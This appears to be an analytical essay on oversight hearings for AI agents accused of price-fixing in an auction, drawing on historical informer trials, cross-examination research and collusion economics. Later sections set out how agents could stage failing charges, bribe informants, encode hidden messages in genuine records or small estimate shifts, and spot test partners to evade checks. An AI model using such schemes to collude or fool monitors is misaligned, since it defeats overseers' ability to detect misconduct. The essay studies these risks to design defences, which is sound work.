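A trial from December 1744 shows more clearly how a false charge failed. The thief-taker Alexander Forfar accused Ann Collier of attacking and robbing him. His own assistant told the court that Forfar had said her conviction would buy them a good Christmas. A court officer testified that Forfar had agreed to swear that another man took part, whether he had or not. The jury acquitted Collier. Forfar seems to have quarrelled with his fellow thief-takers over earlier rewards, so people who knew about his methods had a reason to expose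 him. The officer in the bidding case can't count on such witnesses. If the informant invented the chat room conversation, only the agents it accused could contradict it, and they would deny the deal even if it were real.

An informer could also answer a good question plausibly whether he remembered the answer or made it up. Lemmings describes a burglary trial from October 1732 in which an accomplice, testifying in return for immunity, said that his partner had gone back to a house after a woman there disturbed them. A juror asked how the partner had dared to return. The accomplice replied that they had left some of the goods outside, so there was little danger.

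Judges also began to apply a corroboration rule, perhaps because questioning had such limits. The defendant went free if the only evidence came from an accomplice. Judges used the rule in three trials in December 1744. It doesn't require anyone to detect a lie, but it frees a guilty person whose only witness is a partner in the crime. The only witnesses to a secret deal between AI agents may be the agents who took part in it.

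### The Macdaniel gang

Cross-examination could quickly end a weak accuser's case. In October 1754, a man who had been drunk in an alehouse accused Elizabeth Woodcock of stealing a few shillings from him. Her lawyer undermined his evidence, and the judge stopped the case after the prosecution witnesses had testified.

Stephen Macdaniel and his associates were thief-takers who manufactured crimes to collect rewards. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a pamphlet from 1755, describes a porter named Kidden who was wrongly convicted of highway robbery on their evidence and hanged. *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy* reports that they also got two boys to commit a robbery so that they could claim the reward for convicting them. Its title claims that their false testimony led to seventy deaths and earned them £1,720, but the book is a polemic and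 may exaggerate these figures. The pamphlet credits the gang's capture to the "vigilance and industry" of a Mr Cox, who investigated them, and not to a lawyer's questions.

Questioning would have had little chance of exposing the staged robbery, because the robbery really took place. A lawyer who asked about the time, the place and the stolen goods would have heard true answers. The witnesses lied by leaving out that they had arranged it.

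An informant could do the same by suggesting the £400 minimum bid itself, waiting for the accused to agree, and reporting it. The auction platform's signed log would then support the charge. The officer would notice the trick only by reading both agents' messages and checking who first proposed the deal. The accused might still deserve some penalty, since it agreed. But if the company also rewards the informant, it encourages informants to cause the offences it wants to prevent.

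In 1730s London, threats against informers deterred honest ones along with dishonest ones. From 1737, the government paid people who informed on unlicensed gin sellers even when the seller couldn't afford the fine, and prosecutions rose sharply. Londoners responded by prosecuting the informers. Courts convicted 17 of 26 on perjury charges, though many of the prosecutions against informers were probably vexatious, according to London Lives. Mobs beat at least four informers to death. By the end of 1738, constables were reluctant to arrest gin sellers and magistrates had stopped encouraging prosecutions. A penalty for every failed charge in a hearing would similarly deter honest accusers as well as dishonest ones.

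### Do jurors discount a paid witness?

In 1904, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Its most obvious use against a paid witness is to reveal the payment, but this helps only if jurors then give the testimony less weight.

*The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making* (Neuschatz, Lawson and Swanner, 2008) reports two experiments in which mock jurors read a trial transcript. In most versions, a witness testified that the defendant had confessed to him. The witness was an accomplice, an ordinary member of the community, or a jailhouse informant, meaning a prisoner who reports what another prisoner told him. Half of these versions made clear that the witness would get leniency or a reward for testifying.

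Knowing about the incentive made no difference to the verdicts. The Jury Expert, a publication on jury research, also reports that people in the second experiment attributed the accomplice's and the informant's motives to personal factors instead of their situation. A juror who thinks this way might decide that a prisoner came forward out of guilt, even after reading that prosecutors had offered him a shorter sentence.

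A more charitable explanation for the verdicts is that jurors may already assume every jailhouse informant gets something in return, so they learn nothing new from being told about the deal. They also only read about the witness, whereas an Old Bailey jury watched a lawyer press the witness in person and might well have hated thief-takers already. Still, the company shouldn't assume that noting the informant's reward in the case file will make the officer cautious enough.

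Suppose that 70% of charges from unrewarded informants are true, but only 40% of those from rewarded ones. If the evidence in a case multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, the charge is 90% likely to be true when the informant is unrewarded and 73% likely when the informant is rewarded. An officer who ignores the reward would treat these cases alike. If the judge is a model, the company can test whether it ignores the reward by giving it the same file with and without mention of the reward and comparing the verdicts.

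An informant's history might help more. *Secondary confessions, expert testimony, and unreliable testimony* (Neuschatz, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2012) describes mock trials in which jurors learned that a jailhouse informant had testified in 0, 5 or 20 earlier cases. This count is hard to interpret, because twenty appearances could mean that the man is reliable or that he sells testimony. A company can tell its officer how many of the informant's earlier charges were later confirmed by records, which is much easier to use.

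Jailhouse informants give evidence much like the informant's story about the chat room. Both kinds of informant report a private conversation that left no record, and either could have picked up convincing details elsewhere. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records wrongful convictions in the United States, found testimony from jailhouse informants in 8% of its cases. The true figure is probably higher, since nobody can identify every unreliable informant.

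Presumably, in most of those trials a defence lawyer had the chance to question the informant, and the jury convicted anyway. So cross-examination can fail against an invented confession. The 8% doesn't measure how often it fails, because a case in which the questions worked would have ended in an acquittal and never reached the registry. It also doesn't show that jailhouse informants are less reliable than other witnesses, since that would require knowing how often they testify against guilty defendants.

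### What questioning does to honest witnesses

Wigmore's claim also requires honest witnesses to stand up to questioning. *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews experiments that test whether children do. In the first of a series, Zajac and Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what had happened, ending with four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and then a questioner tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. If a child had said she tried on handcuffs, the questioner might reply that somebody must have told her to say so.

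Under this pressure, 85% of the children changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing. Children aged 9 and 10 did better because they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

Simple arithmetic explains why this does so much damage. Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no answers that a witness gets right at first, *c* the share of right answers that questioning makes the witness change, and *w* the share of wrong ones. Accuracy improves only if

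(1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*.

Challenging every answer can do more harm when the witness is more accurate, because there are more right answers to lose. If a witness starts out 90% accurate, cross-examination improves accuracy only if wrong answers are more than nine times as likely to change as right ones. If that witness gave up 43% of the right answers, accuracy would fall to 61% even if every wrong answer were corrected.

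Adults also change their answers under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched in pairs and then discussed it, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions. Their accounts were less accurate than those of students who had watched alone. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined each student and tried to change their mind on four points. Nearly three-quarters changed their answer on at least one, and accuracy fell by 26%. The students who had watched alone were no longer more accurate than the others. But every student was cross-examined, so some of the fall could be due to forgetting over the four weeks.

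In a later online experiment, 151 adults answered a mixture of plain and lawyerly questions about a mock theft after a delay of three to five days. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, so their accuracy fell from about 77% to 65%. In a comparison group of 30 who got only plain questions, accuracy fell from 73% to 65%, so most of the drop probably came from the delay or from answering twice. Leading questions did little harm. The worst results came from questions containing "not", such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", apparently because people who remembered the lockers didn't know whether to answer yes or no.

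For children, the comparison is less favorable to cross-examination. Zajac and colleagues report that accuracy fell when an interviewer merely repeated the original questions, but fell several times as far under cross-examination.

Fogliati and Bussey (2015), in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, tested Wigmore's claim on witnesses who, unlike those above, were trying to lie. They staged an event for 149 children. They coached some to report a misdeed they hadn't seen, coached others to deny one they had, and left a third group to report truthfully what they saw. Cross-examination got the truth out of the coached children more often than repeating the first interview did. But it also made uncoached children take back true accusations.

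Both results would follow if the questioner simply pushes witnesses away from whatever they said first. When only two answers are possible, that pressure moves liars toward the truth and honest witnesses away from it. Withdrawing a charge is therefore weaker evidence that it was false than it seems. Suppose that 60% of lying informants would withdraw a charge under hostile questioning, and so would 30% of honest ones. If the officer first thought the charge equally likely to be true or false, a withdrawal should leave her only 67% sure that it was false.

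Watching a cross-examination may not help an observer much in detecting lies. In one experiment, adults judging whether children were lying were right 49% of the time after ordinary questioning and 52% after cross-examination. Guessing would have scored about 50%.

### Who should ask the questions?

In countries such as France and Germany, judges do most of the questioning of witnesses. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared this inquisitorial procedure with the adversarial one in a laboratory, and found that the better procedure depended on who held the information.

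In the bidding case, if the informant and the accused were both in the chat room, each knows which of the other's statements to challenge. But only the accused knows how it set its prices, so the informant may not know what to ask about them. An officer who can demand the accused's pricing records could learn more by herself.

The research on children offers a reason to let the officer question first in either case. Open requests, such as asking a witness to tell everything that happened, tend to produce accurate answers. Lawyers' handbooks warn against them in cross-examination because the witness might say something that hurts the lawyer's case. The officer has no case to protect, so she can take each agent's account in its own words before the other side challenges it. She can also insist that the challenges be short and contain no double negatives.

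### Do agents give way as people do?

A week after cross-examination, a new interviewer asked children the original questions again, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had still remembered the event during cross-examination but had given in to the questioner. A court can rarely repeat an interview like this, but a company can do it in minutes by questioning a copy of the agent saved before the hostile questions began. If an agent changes its answer only under pressure, and changes it to match whatever the questioner suggests, the officer should rely on the answer it gave before.

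Unlike a child witness, a fresh copy of an agent doesn't get tired or agree to something so that it can go home. But the tests described earlier, in which agents accepted blame for things they hadn't done, suggest that a model can give in to a confident accusation without anything like fear. The police-station experiment would be easy to repeat with agents. A company could give them a task with a complete log, question some copies neutrally and others aggressively, and count how many right and wrong answers each group changed. The company would then have *c* and *w* for its own models, which it can't get from the figures for 6-year-olds.

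Other parts of the human record apply poorly to AI agents. Hawkins expected guilt to show in a defendant's face and voice, but an agent that writes text has neither, and it can produce the tone of an honest witness at will. Waller risked the pillory, but an agent may not care about any penalty the company can impose. However, the company can use logs to settle many questions that an eighteenth-century jury had to decide from testimony. A complete activity log might have cleared an AI equivalent of Kidden, though it would have helped the two boys less because they did commit the robbery.

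Preparation could help both honest and dishonest agents. Researchers have found that children are better at keeping to accurate answers after a short practice session in which they face cross-examination questions on an unrelated topic and get feedback. A company could train its agents the same way, so that they stop abandoning true statements under pressure. But an informant making a false accusation could also practise, by testing its story on thousands of simulated cross-examiners before filing its report.

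## What happens when the informant and the accused secretly cooperate?

A hearing relies on the informant and the accused wanting opposite verdicts, but these two bidding agents may want the same one. The informant was in the chat room with the accused and C, and its firm also earns more when winning bids stay above £400. If the informant has joined the deal, it may gain more from a charge that fails than from one that succeeds, and it can plan the hearing with the accused in advance.

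### What the pair could stage

The simplest plan is for the informant to bring a weak charge that fails. It reports the deal but gives the wrong day for the conversation, the accused produces connection records showing that it was offline that day, and the officer clears the accused. Her verdict is sensible, since the records are genuine. The pair benefits most if the hospital group treats the acquittal as final, or if the failed charge makes the officer doubt a later, honest report about the same agents.

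The accused could instead confess to something small, such as chatting with rival bidders, accept a week's suspension, and hope that the officer stops looking at prices. Cartels face a similar temptation. Competition authorities often go easier on a firm that confesses, and some give a firm caught in one cartel extra credit for reporting another. Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders*, use a formal model to show that linking leniency across products can reduce detection, and that firms gain a reason to create "sacrificial cartels" in minor products to protect more valuable ones. An agent that expects leniency for confessing could likewise keep a minor offence in reserve.

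The pair could also blame an innocent third agent. If the informant and the accused both say that D proposed the £400 minimum, they seem to the officer to be two opponents agreeing with each other against their own interests.

Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport its findings from paying it beforehand not to investigate. An informant that has agreed not to investigate brings no charge, so there is no hearing, and no rule about questions or rebuttals can expose the collusion.

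### How much is an acquittal worth?

Suppose half of all accused agents are guilty and the hearing is right 80% of the time. If nobody colludes, an acquitted agent has a 20% chance of being guilty.

Now suppose that 30% of pairs collude, whether or not the accused is guilty, and always obtain an acquittal. Of 1,000 accused agents, 500 are guilty. Collusion frees 150 of them, and the hearing wrongly clears 70 of the other 350, which makes 220. Of the 500 innocent agents, 150 go free through collusion and the hearing correctly clears 280, which makes 430. An acquitted agent is therefore guilty with a probability of 220/650, or about 34%. For a share *k* of colluding pairs, the probability is

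(0.2 + 0.8*k*) / (1 + *k*).

If every pair colludes, this reaches 50%, and an acquittal tells the officer nothing.

An innocent accused agent has less reason to collude, since it would probably win anyway. If only guilty agents collude and 30% of them succeed, hearings clear 220 guilty agents and 400 innocent ones. The chance that an acquitted agent is guilty then rises slightly, to 35%.

Convictions are as reliable as before. In the first version, the hearing convicts 280 guilty agents and 70 innocent ones, so 80% of convictions are still correct. The company could notice that 65% of hearings now end in acquittal instead of 50%, but it would see the same rise without collusion if 75% of charges were false.

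Joint blame makes convictions less reliable instead. Suppose a second agent confirms 80% of true charges and 10% of false ones. If a charge against D starts out equally likely to be true or false, a confirmation makes it 89% likely to be true. If 30% of pairs have agreed that the second agent will confirm whatever the first says, the confirmation rates across all pairs rise to 86% for true charges and 37% for false ones, and a confirmed charge is only 70% likely to be true.

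### When do opposed payoffs keep them apart?

Constant-sum payoffs discourage collusion because no verdict can raise the pair's combined payoff. They also make each agent willing to expose the other's lies, which is why Kovařík and Carey could leave lying out of their analysis. A colluding opponent won't point out a lie, so the officer may never learn that a claim needed testing.

*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a forum post, argues that debate depends critically on these opposed payoffs and that seemingly helpful changes might break it. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that making debaters opponents can be worse than having them cooperate, at least when the purpose is to learn from them. Chen and colleagues also got better verdicts by telling debaters to look for the truth together. Those debaters cooperate openly on a goal someone else chose, whereas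 the bidding agents would hide both their cooperation and their goal. Even with open cooperation, debaters in one format that Chen and colleagues studied nearly copied each other's arguments instead of checking independently, and agreement of that kind adds little evidence.

Constant-sum payoffs fail when the agents have something to protect outside the hearing. For example, if the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but a failed charge preserves an arrangement worth 30 to the pair, the two agents together gain 30 when the charge fails.

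| | True charge upheld | Charge staged to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Informant, from the verdict | +10 | −10 |
| Accused, from the verdict | −10 | +10 |
| The arrangement | 0 | +30 |
| Total for the pair | 0 | +30 |

If the agents can make binding side payments, they will make the charge fail on purpose and divide the 30. Suppose the accused receives the arrangement's profits first. It then has 40 after an acquittal and −10 after a conviction, so it would pay up to 50 to avoid conviction. The informant loses 10 when the charge fails, so the largest bribe leaves it with 40. A true report must therefore pay the informant more than 40.

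Raising both sides' stakes equally doesn't prevent the bribe. If the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 100, the verdict still nets the pair zero and the arrangement still adds 30. The accused would now pay up to 230 to escape conviction, leaving the informant with 130 instead of the 100 it could earn honestly. To prevent the bribe, the company has to give the informant at least 30 more than it takes from the accused, and cover the difference itself. Kofman and Lawarrée describe the same effect in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). In their model of managers and auditors, a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer, and so raises the cost of preventing collusion.

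In a single round without enforceable payments, the promise of a bribe isn't credible. The accused has no reason to pay once the charge has failed, and if it pays first, the informant can keep the money and report the deal anyway. The informant therefore does better to take the 10 for a true report. But if the informant's own firm profits directly from the arrangement and receives more than 20 of the 30, the informant gains by losing the hearing on purpose, even without the promise of a bribe.

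Repeated dealing can replace enforcement. Suppose the same situation keeps arising, with a probability *r* of another round after each one. If the accused ever fails to pay, the informant reports truthfully from then on. Paying a bribe *b* costs the accused *b* now and leaves it 50 − *b* better off in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is *r* / (1 − *r*), so the accused will pay as long as

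*b* < 50*r*.

The informant needs a bribe of more than 20, because the deal makes it lose 10 instead of gaining 10. The pair can therefore sustain the deal if the chance of another round is above 40%. At 90%, the accused can credibly offer almost 45, and the reward for a true report has to exceed about 35 to prevent the deal, close to the 40 needed when payments are enforceable. Transport agents that meet in an auction every weekday are much closer to the 90% case than to a single round.

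All this assumes that each agent cares about its own payoff. If one firm runs both agents, it collects both payoffs and loses nothing whichever agent wins. Agents may also put a group's interests ahead of their own. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, a co-author of an investigation into a hacking incident describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents coordinated without being asked, some at a risk to their own task. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a formal way to determine when a group of language-model agents behaves like a single agent with its own goal. It notes that debate's safety guarantees could fail if the debaters formed such a group. Changing each agent's payoff would then do little, because neither would be trying to maximise its own.

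### The trouble with large rewards

The economist Jean Tirole first modelled this kind of bribery in 1986. His model has an employer, a worker and a supervisor who checks on the worker. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Tirole found that under some conditions the employer loses nothing by designing the contract so that no bribe is worth taking. One way is to pay the supervisor as much for exposing the worker as the worker would pay for silence. The reward of more than 40 in the bidding case works the same way.

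Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, show why such rewards can backfire. Their model has the same employer, worker and supervisor. The supervisor can still only hide evidence when acting alone, but can now forge it with the worker's help. For example, a police officer and a driver who cooperate can easily swap a tainted blood sample for a clean one.

Suppose the employer pays the worker 40 for proof that the worker made an effort, and nothing otherwise. If the supervisor finds no evidence either way, the two can forge the proof and share the 40. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor 40 for reporting that it found nothing. But then a supervisor that finds real proof of effort earns 40 by hiding it and nothing by handing it over. It can hide the proof, or demand money from a worker who did nothing wrong in exchange for reporting it.

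The best contract in this model tolerates some bribery but never extortion. A worker without proof has to give up part of the 40 as a bribe, so genuine proof is still worth more. Extortion takes money from a worker who made the effort, which weakens the reason to make it. Khalil and colleagues also find that the employer can deter bribery without encouraging extortion when nobody can forge the evidence, even by working together.

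The advice to tolerate some bribery doesn't apply well here, because a bribe in their model mainly makes it more expensive to motivate one worker. If the informant takes a bribe to protect the price-fixing deal, the hospital group keeps overpaying at every auction, and a concealed act of sabotage could cost far more than the largest reward. Their warning about rewards still applies. With a penalty of 40 for an exposed lie and a reward of 10, a false charge is profitable on average only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. Raising the reward to 40 lowers that threshold to 50%. Both thresholds would be lower if some failed lies were never exposed.

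The company can limit this danger by paying the large reward only when checkable evidence confirms the charge. The informant could earn more than 40 for producing the signed message of 3 March together with bid records that show what "the floor" meant, but little for its account of the chat room, so it would gain much less from inventing a conversation. But the accused can still outbid the company when nobody kept a record, which is when the officer most needs an honest informant.

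### Comparing two accounts

The company might avoid paying large rewards by checking each agent's account against the other's. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study this possibility using the example of a government that wants to know how much two people would value a public good, such as a park. Each person knows only their own valuation, but if one values the park highly, the other probably does too. If they don't collude, the government can make each person's tax depend on the other's answer and learn the truth at no extra cost, even when the link between the two valuations is weak.

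If the two people collude, they can coordinate their answers. To get truthful answers, the government generally has to build more or less than it would ideally choose, so that colluding is not worthwhile. This loss nearly disappears when the two people's valuations almost always match, because the government can then refuse to build whenever their answers differ. That rule breaks up the collusive agreement and does little harm, since honest people seldom give different answers.

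The model may not apply to two AI agents, because its colluders each hold private information that they can't prove to their partner, as in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997). AI agents may be able to exchange their complete logs, and Laffont and Martimort note that the problem is quite different when closely matched colluders can show each other what they know. The rule sounds promising for agents that were in the same chat room because their information matches almost perfectly, but that is also the case in which this difference matters. Like any rule that punishes disagreement, it would also penalise an innocent agent for denying a false charge.

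The same paper assumes that side deals are enforceable, even where no court would uphold them. It justifies this as a stand-in for repeated dealing and as an upper limit on what a coalition could achieve. A company that designs its rules against enforceable deals is therefore being cautious, but perhaps only slightly if its agents deal with each other every day.

### Adding a second informant

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers an employer who can't find a supervisor who refuses bribes. It suggests using two supervisors and rewarding each for exposing the other.

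If the arrangement is again worth 30, the accused can offer 15 to each of two informants for reporting that they found nothing. The company announces that if their reports differ, the informant with evidence receives 16 and the other loses 16.

| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0 | 16 |
| Lie | 15 − 16 = −1 | 15 |

Each informant does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. Both would prefer that they both lie and keep 15 each, but neither can rely on the other to lie. If the scheme works, the company never has to pay the 16.

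Sending two informants every time may cost too much, so Kofman and Lawarrée ask whether the employer could send the second only some of the time, after the first reports nothing. They find that a heavier punishment doesn't make up for the missing checks if the employer never tells the informants which of them went first. Each may expect the other to take the bribe, and then neither exposes anyone and even an unlimited punishment has no effect. Always telling them doesn't work either, because the accused can give the first informant almost nothing and offer the second as much as the employer would.

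Kofman and Lawarrée's solution is to tell the second informant its position only sometimes. An informant that knows it came second also knows that the first one lied, so it will want at least the full reward to keep quiet. The accused can't tell whether the informant knows, and can't afford to pay that much every time. In the bidding case, the company could send a second informant half the time and tell half of those that they are second. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a reward of 25 and a punishment of 70 would then be enough to protect against an arrangement worth 30. A company can do this easily with AI agents because it controls what each agent reads before it starts.

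Kofman and Lawarrée point out that the scheme only works if the two supervisors can't communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely when they meet repeatedly. They think an employer with a large pool of supervisors can prevent communication. This is harder to guarantee with AI agents that have found ways to leave each other messages, and copies of one model may reach the same decision without communicating. The punishment also has to matter to the agent that receives it.

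A more basic problem is that these models assume the supervisor always finds the truth and has evidence of it, so any disagreement shows who lied. They also assume that the supervisor can't alter the evidence without the worker's help, which rules out false charges. If two informants disagree about whether the accused proposed £400 in the unlogged chat room, the company has no record to show which of them to punish.

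Competition authorities face a related choice about whom to reward when several conspirators come forward. Using a formal model, Sauvagnat (2010) finds in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* that the best rule gives amnesty only if a single cartel member reports. If the officer adopted this rule, C and the accused could not both confess to a minor offence and go free. But the officer also wants a second account to compare with the first, and the rule discourages agents from reporting if they think another agent already has. She could keep the amnesty for a sole informant and still question the other agents, without offering them anything for agreeing.

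### Can an honest hearing carry a hidden message?

Agents may also cooperate through what they choose to say in the hearing, without changing the verdict. Holland and colleagues show how a debater can serve a hidden aim by choosing which correct claims to make. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe uses accurate evidence that also suggests somebody neglected the bridge's maintenance, which nobody asked about.

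Even a correct answer to a simple request can reveal a hidden fact. In another example, a program searches a list for a marked entry, and any marked entry counts as correct. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and a hidden fact determines which half. Someone who sees only where the program's answer came from can guess the hidden fact correctly three times out of four. If the program can choose where to search first, it can make that guess more reliable while still giving only correct answers.

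When several records would answer the officer's question, an accused agent can choose which one to produce. Twenty choices between two equally good records are enough to encode one of about a million messages, even though every record is genuine. If C's firm receives the transcript, C could read the message. This extends the argument of Holland and colleagues, who measure what reaches the judge and don't model two agents signalling to each other.

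Their main result concerns the stepwise debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one agent estimates a probability at each step and a cross-examiner may dispute any estimate. The first agent shifts every estimate by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the secret. Over *T* steps, the information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until a fixed share of the secret is revealed. Halving Δ therefore means that revealing as much takes up to four times as many steps. If Δ is below a certain size, an honest cross-examiner has no single estimate worth disputing, and the first agent's chance of winning hardly changes.

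Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner dispute the average error over a run of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady shift doesn't. Over a run of 100 steps, the smallest shift the cross-examiner can object to is a tenth the size of the smallest it could object to in a single step. In their analysis, an honest agent with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an agent whose shift is large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must do extra checking. Even the largest shifts that they prove harmless to the agent's chances can be detected only over runs of more than 256 steps.

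The remedy depends on an honest cross-examiner, so it fails if that agent is part of the scheme. It also targets only one way of hiding information and doesn't make the transcript confidential. Holland and colleagues also mention restricting who sees the transcript and shortening the exchange, though each would need its own analysis. The officer could do both, and could also choose the records herself when several would suffice.

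### Questioning the agents separately

Separate questioning can expose a badly prepared pair. If the officer asks the informant and the accused how they came to disagree about the date, before either has heard the other, their explanations may not match. Separate questioning works less well when the pair has written a shared script or when both agents run on the same model. A pair can also avoid most of the risk of exposure by telling the truth about everything except the one mistake that makes the charge fail.

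The officer may learn more by asking what the informant left out. An informant with access to the signed message of 3 March would normally use it. If it relied on a wrong date instead, the officer has good reason to ask why, though an incompetent informant could do the same. Before she acquits, she can also search the records for the strongest evidence against the accused, as if the informant had brought no charge. An accused agent that disproves only one detail hasn't answered the rest of the evidence. The search doesn't depend on either agent's honesty, but it can't find messages the agents sent in an unlogged chat room.

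The officer should treat confessions the same way. If the accused admits to chatting with its rivals, she can impose the suspension and still examine the bids. Leniency should cover the offence the accused admitted, and should lapse if the accused turns out to have hidden a larger one.

### Using unrelated models

A company can have an unrelated model review acquittals. In the example where 30% of pairs collude, an acquitted agent has a 34% chance of being guilty. Suppose the reviewer is also right 80% of the time, makes its mistakes independently and does not collude. If it agrees with the acquittal, the chance of guilt falls to about 11%. The chance stays at 34% if the reviewer colludes too.

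Kofman and Lawarrée's earlier paper similarly distinguishes internal auditors, who are free but collude, from external ones, who charge but don't collude. A model from another developer isn't automatically external in this sense. It is less likely to share the accused's habits of reasoning, but it can still accept a bribe or join an arrangement that benefits both. It matters more that the accused can't contact the reviewing model and doesn't know which model it will be. The company must also be willing to show the reviewer the logs. Kofman and Lawarrée developed their two-supervisor scheme partly for organisations that can't use external auditors, such as the US tax authority, which isn't allowed to release tax returns to them.

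### Test cases with known answers

The company can arrange a violation itself and see whether the hearing catches it. In this example, a hearing without collusion also misses 20% of guilty agents, so one miss doesn't prove collusion. If 30% of pairs collude and always win an acquittal, one miss raises the probability that the tested pair is colluding to 68%. Three misses in a row raise it to 98% if mistakes in hearings without collusion are independent.

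Rare collusion is much harder to find this way. If a pair colludes in only 1% of cases, the company needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one case of collusion. In those tests, it would expect three staged acquittals and about 59 honest mistakes.

A pair may also behave honestly in every test because it has nothing to protect there. The company can make the test more realistic by controlling the accused and having it offer the informant a bribe. This resembles Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, because the informant no longer knows what kind of partner it has. In the earlier example, the best bribe leaves the informant with 40, which is 30 more than it earns by reporting. If it loses 40 for taking a bribe from a test partner, it is 50 worse off than if it had reported and earned 10. The informant should refuse if more than 37.5% of such offers are tests. With a penalty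 of 290, it should refuse even if only slightly more than 9% are tests.

Those percentages hold only if the informant can't tell a test from a real offer. An informant that recognises the company's test partners can refuse every bribe they offer and still accept one from the accused. The company would then take the informant's perfect record as evidence of honesty.
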